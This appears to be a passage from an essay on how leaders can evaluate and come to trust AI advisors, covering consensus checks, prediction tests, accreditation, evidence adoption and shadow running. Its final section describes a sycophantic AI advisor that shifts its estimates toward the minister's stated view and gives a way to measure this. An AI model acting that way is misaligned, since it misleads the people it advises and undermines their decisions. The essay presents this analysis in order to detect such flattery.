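Their historical example is Ulysses Grant's 1863 campaign against Vicksburg in the American Civil War. Grant planned to leave his supply lines, march deep into enemy territory and attack the city from the rear. This broke the military rules of the time, and General William Sherman, who served under him, predicted defeat. Sherman did his part anyway, and Vicksburg fell.

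The Vicksburg example doesn't support the point Hill and Blair need. Sherman understood Grant's plan well enough to object to its risk, and he obeyed a superior he trusted. Following an AI's plan that nobody can understand would require much more trust. Vicksburg is also a case where the bold plan worked. If Grant had abandoned his supplies and lost his army, the example would count against trusting strange advice.

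The evidence from games has a similar weakness. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can play itself over and over and learn which moves work. Nobody has a simulator of war or diplomacy accurate enough to train a program this way. AlphaGo's Move 37 therefore does not show that AI systems will become brilliant strategists, though they still may.

Hill and Blair make a stronger argument about explanations. A leader who insists on understanding everything will also be slow. They cite a 2024 Carnegie Endowment study of a simulated crisis over Taiwan, in which leaders hesitated to act on an AI's recommendations while they questioned its logic.

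### Checking one AI against another

Hill and Blair's remedy comes from artillery, where crews fire only if independent calculations of the aim agree. They propose giving the same problem to several AI systems developed by different teams. If the systems agree, the recommendation goes to the commander. If they disagree, people look for the bias or bad data behind the difference. Hill and Blair call the first process calibration by consensus and the second calibration by disagreement.

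How much this helps depends on whether the systems make the same mistakes. If three systems each get a yes/no question wrong 20% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a unanimous answer is wrong only 1.5% of the time. But if half of each system's mistakes have a cause that misleads all three together, such as false reports in the data they all learned from, a unanimous answer is wrong 14% of the time, and a commander who had seen only the 1.5% figure would trust the systems far too much.

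Requiring consensus may also lead commanders to reject the advice it is meant to help them trust. An aiming calculation has one right answer, but a war can have several good strategies, so three good systems could each recommend a different one. If the best strategy is as unusual as Hill and Blair expect, perhaps only one system will find it. A commander would then have to settle the disagreement, even though Hill and Blair themselves argue that commanders can't understand such a strategy well enough to judge it.

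### What a leader can check without full understanding

A leader can test a plan without following all the reasoning behind it. Suppose the AI recommends evacuating the embassy by river, although everyone in the ministry expected to use the road. The minister can't reconstruct how it compared thousands of possible routes, but her staff can check:

- the facts it depends on, such as whether there are enough boats and whether the river is deep enough this month
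- its predictions about what will happen first, such as when the rebels will cut the road
- whether the advice changes when it should, for example if the staff tell the AI that friendly troops now hold the road
- what happens if the plan fails, including whether the boats could turn back

Early predictions can be especially informative. Suppose the minister puts the chance that the AI understands the situation better than her staff at 30%. It makes three predictions for the coming week, each with an 80% chance of coming true if it does understand the situation better and a 30% chance if it doesn't. If the predictions are independent and all three come true, her odds rise by a factor of (0.8 / 0.3)³, or about 19, and the probability rises from 30% to 89%. She can use this evidence only if the rebels don't force her to act before the week is over.

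These checks can expose a bad plan, and they limit the damage if she follows one, but none of them proves that the river is the best route. Sherman could have used them too, for instance by asking whether the army would find enough food on the march.

Leaders place unwarranted trust in AI advice when they judge its reasons by how well they are written. A chatbot can argue equally fluently for the road or the river, and participants in the puzzle experiments usually followed its wrong answers when it explained them. A minister can protect herself a little by asking for the best case against the recommendation and giving both cases to someone who knows the river.

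### What staff can vouch for

Most ministers would leave these checks to other people and trust the advisor because someone they already trust recommends it. Hughes and colleagues' research for British intelligence suggests how those people should present AI's contribution. Besides the exercise with 16 senior officials, they drew on interviews and focus groups with 30 participants. Hughes and colleagues recommend that the government:

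- keep the main assessment readable for people without technical training, and supply details of the system's performance and limits to anyone who asks
- offer a short, optional briefing by experts immediately before a high-stakes decision that depends on AI
- teach decision-makers and their staff the basics of AI and how the government tests it
- agree on standard wording for AI's limitations, and on when an assessment needs to mention AI at all
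- accredit AI systems against minimum standards, and make each organisation check that a system suits its particular problem

The exercise shows why they want technical detail in a separate layer. Participants who knew about AI led the conversation, and others were left out of parts of it. One said, "I just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision." An interviewee also warned that describing a tool at length might make leaders give it more weight and discard other sources.

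Hughes and colleagues propose that analysts condense a model's technical measures into two, its accuracy and its consistency over time, and then combine those into a single confidence rating. A single rating suits a busy minister, but it doesn't show whether it is based on the model's record on trade or on war. The approach also fits intelligence better than advice, because an analyst can take responsibility for whether a report is accurate, but an aide who vouches for an AI's recommendation is helping to make the minister's decision.

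An aide's endorsement of an AI system tells a minister more if he rarely endorses bad ones. Suppose she thinks a new system has a 50% chance of being good, and her aide would endorse a good system 90% of the time. If he would also endorse a bad one 60% of the time, because he likes new technology or chose the supplier himself, his endorsement raises the chance that the system is good to only 60%. If he would endorse a bad one 20% of the time, it raises the chance to 82%. She can learn which kind of aide he is by asking which systems he has rejected.

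People can also keep vouching for a model after their reasons no longer hold. An aide who tested a model in January may still be recommending it in June, after the supplier has replaced it.

### What outside tests can add

Unlike a minister's staff, outside testers can put thousands of questions to a model in a day, compare suppliers, and look for bias without worrying about the minister's opinion of them. Such tests help when a system built for one narrow purpose has no track record, a problem that participants in Hughes's research raised.

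Testers can also ask the same question many times, since a chatbot may answer it differently each time. In one of Miller's examples, a test with 198 questions can detect a difference as small as 13.2 percentage points between two models if each model answers once. If each answers ten times and the testers average the results, the test can detect a difference of 7.5 points. Asking repeatedly also helps with a single decision. If the AI recommends withdrawal in six of ten attempts, a minister who asked only once would mistake a nearly even split for firm advice.

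A certificate is misleading when it covers less than its reader thinks. The supplier may know what kind of questions the test contains and train the model on similar ones. Testers prefer questions with definite answers, so a model could pass without giving any strategic advice. Approval also goes out of date even if nobody changes the model. Hughes and colleagues cite research by Vela and others (2022), in which 91% of machine-learning models got worse over time as the world changed from what their training data described. That research predates today's chatbots, but a chatbot whose training data describes a government before a coup has the same problem.

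Accreditation works best as a minimum standard, with an expiry date and a list of the decisions it covers. It can rule out an insecure or badly biased system, but the minister still has to judge whether to believe each recommendation.

### Why good results may change nothing

Even excellent test results may not affect whether leaders use a system. Some potential users of the US intelligence agencies' prediction market had never heard of it. DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024) studied a simpler case in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, where the officials concerned had helped run the tests.

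Between 2015 and 2019, 30 US cities ran 73 randomised trials with the Behavioural Insights Team, an organisation that applies psychology to public services. They tested new versions of letters and emails that asked people, for example, to pay a bill on time. The new versions raised the share of people who responded by 1.9 percentage points on average, from about 15%. From March 2021, DellaVigna and colleagues asked every department involved whether it now used the version it had tested. Departments had adopted the new version after only 27% of the trials.

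| | Share of trials that led to adoption |
|---|---|
| The new version did worse | 25% |
| It did better, but not by a statistically significant amount | 25% |
| It did significantly better | 30% |
| The city's contact for the trial had left | 19% |
| The contact still worked there | 33% |
| The city had not sent this kind of message before | 12% |
| The trial changed a message the city already sent | 67% |

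Cities were much more likely to adopt a new version of a message if they already had a routine it could fit into. The strength of the evidence hardly mattered. Researchers and practitioners whom DellaVigna and colleagues surveyed had expected adoption to be 11 percentage points higher for existing messages, but it was 55 points higher. The gap was about as large between trials within the same city, so differences in how well cities are run do not explain it. In a follow-up survey, city employees said that priority from decision-makers would help adoption most, and that stronger evidence was among the things that would help least.

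The trials concerned routine letters, and nobody randomly assigned cities to test an old message or a new one. A prime minister choosing an advisor may also care more about evidence than a department choosing a reminder. Still, if cities rarely kept using low-cost letters without an existing routine, governments may not keep using AI advice without one either. A ministry would probably do better to add the AI's forecast to a paper the minister already reads than to create a new report. But the same inertia could keep the forecast there after the model became unreliable, much as cities adopted a quarter of the versions that had done worse.

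### Shadow running, step by step

Shadow running builds a record inside an existing routine, without anyone acting on the AI's advice. Suppose the foreign ministry reviews staffing every month at 25 embassies in unstable countries. It could proceed like this:

1. Officials fix the options, which are to keep everyone, send families home or withdraw all staff. They also fix the model and the wording of the request.
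2. They write two questions for each embassy that will have clear answers in 30 days, such as whether commercial flights will stop.
3. Before the review, each committee member writes down her forecasts and the option she prefers.
4. An official gives the AI the same papers and seals its forecasts and recommendations. Members can't simply adopt an answer they haven't seen.
5. The committee decides, and the ministry acts as usual.
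6. Thirty days later, someone outside the committee establishes what happened and scores both sides.
7. Twice a year, the committee studies the cases where it and the AI disagreed.
8. If the AI has done well, members begin to see its answers, but only after they have written down their own. The ministry can now measure how far they rely on it.
9. When the supplier replaces the model, officials test the new one on recent papers from the archive and start again at step 4.

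This produces 50 forecasts a month, enough to detect a lead of 0.05 in under six months if the questions are independent. They may not be, since one war could threaten several embassies, so 20 months is a safer guess.

The recommendations take about as long to judge. If the AI and the committee disagree about one embassy in ten, they will have 2.5 disagreements a month. With the same standards of proof, the ministry needs about 47 disagreements, or 19 months, to distinguish an AI that is right in 70% of them from a coin toss.

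Officials also have to agree in advance on what counts as a correct recommendation. Withdrawing staff can be the right decision even if the rebels never come. The ministry could decide, for example, that leaving staff in danger is 20 times as bad as withdrawing them unnecessarily, and score each recommendation accordingly.

The method suits embassy staffing because the choice has little effect on whether rebels attack, so officials can see roughly what would have happened if they had followed the AI. It would work much worse for a threat of sanctions, which is meant to change what the other government does.

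Even a careful shadow run could therefore lead to unwarranted trust. A minister who sees 20 months of good advice about embassies may assume that the AI is equally good at deciding whether to intervene in the war. The record can't support that assumption, although it is better evidence than a demonstration by the supplier. Similarly, a military headquarters could start with its supply convoys and an AI company with its product launches, but neither record would show how good the AI's advice is on their largest decisions.

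### An advisor that flatters

An AI advisor that tells its user what she wants to hear could pass all of these checks and still give her bad advice once she has said what she thinks. Its track record might be excellent because officials had asked it neutral questions. Its reasons would be persuasive because it would choose them to suit her. Her staff might like it for keeping her in a good mood, and outside testers might miss the problem because they would not know her opinions.

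Suppose an AI would put the chance that rebels reach the capital at 70% if it didn't know a decision-maker's view, but it moves halfway toward whatever she says. She says 30%, so it answers 50%. She gives its advice a weight of 0.75 and moves to 45%, so the embassy's staff stay. If the AI had given its honest estimate of 70%, the same weight would have taken her to 60%, the point at which she withdraws them. She may also trust the AI more because its answer seemed moderate and close to her own.

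An aide can measure this by giving the AI the same facts twice, in separate conversations, and changing only the opinion he attributes to the minister:

flattery = (advice when she "thinks 90%" − advice when she "thinks 30%") / (90 − 30)

The AI in the example would answer 80% and 50%, which gives a score of 0.5. An advisor that ignored the minister's opinion would score 0. Some change in the answer can be reasonable, because a minister who has dealt with a country for twenty years may know something that is not in the papers. The aide should therefore tell the AI that the minister's opinion rests on the same papers it has, so that it has no good reason to change its answer.

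The minister can avoid part of the problem by asking for advice before she gives her own view. She may still reveal that view if the system remembers their earlier conversations, or if she asks "Is it too early to withdraw?" instead of "Should we withdraw?" Having an aide write the question and ask it in a new conversation would remove most of these clues.
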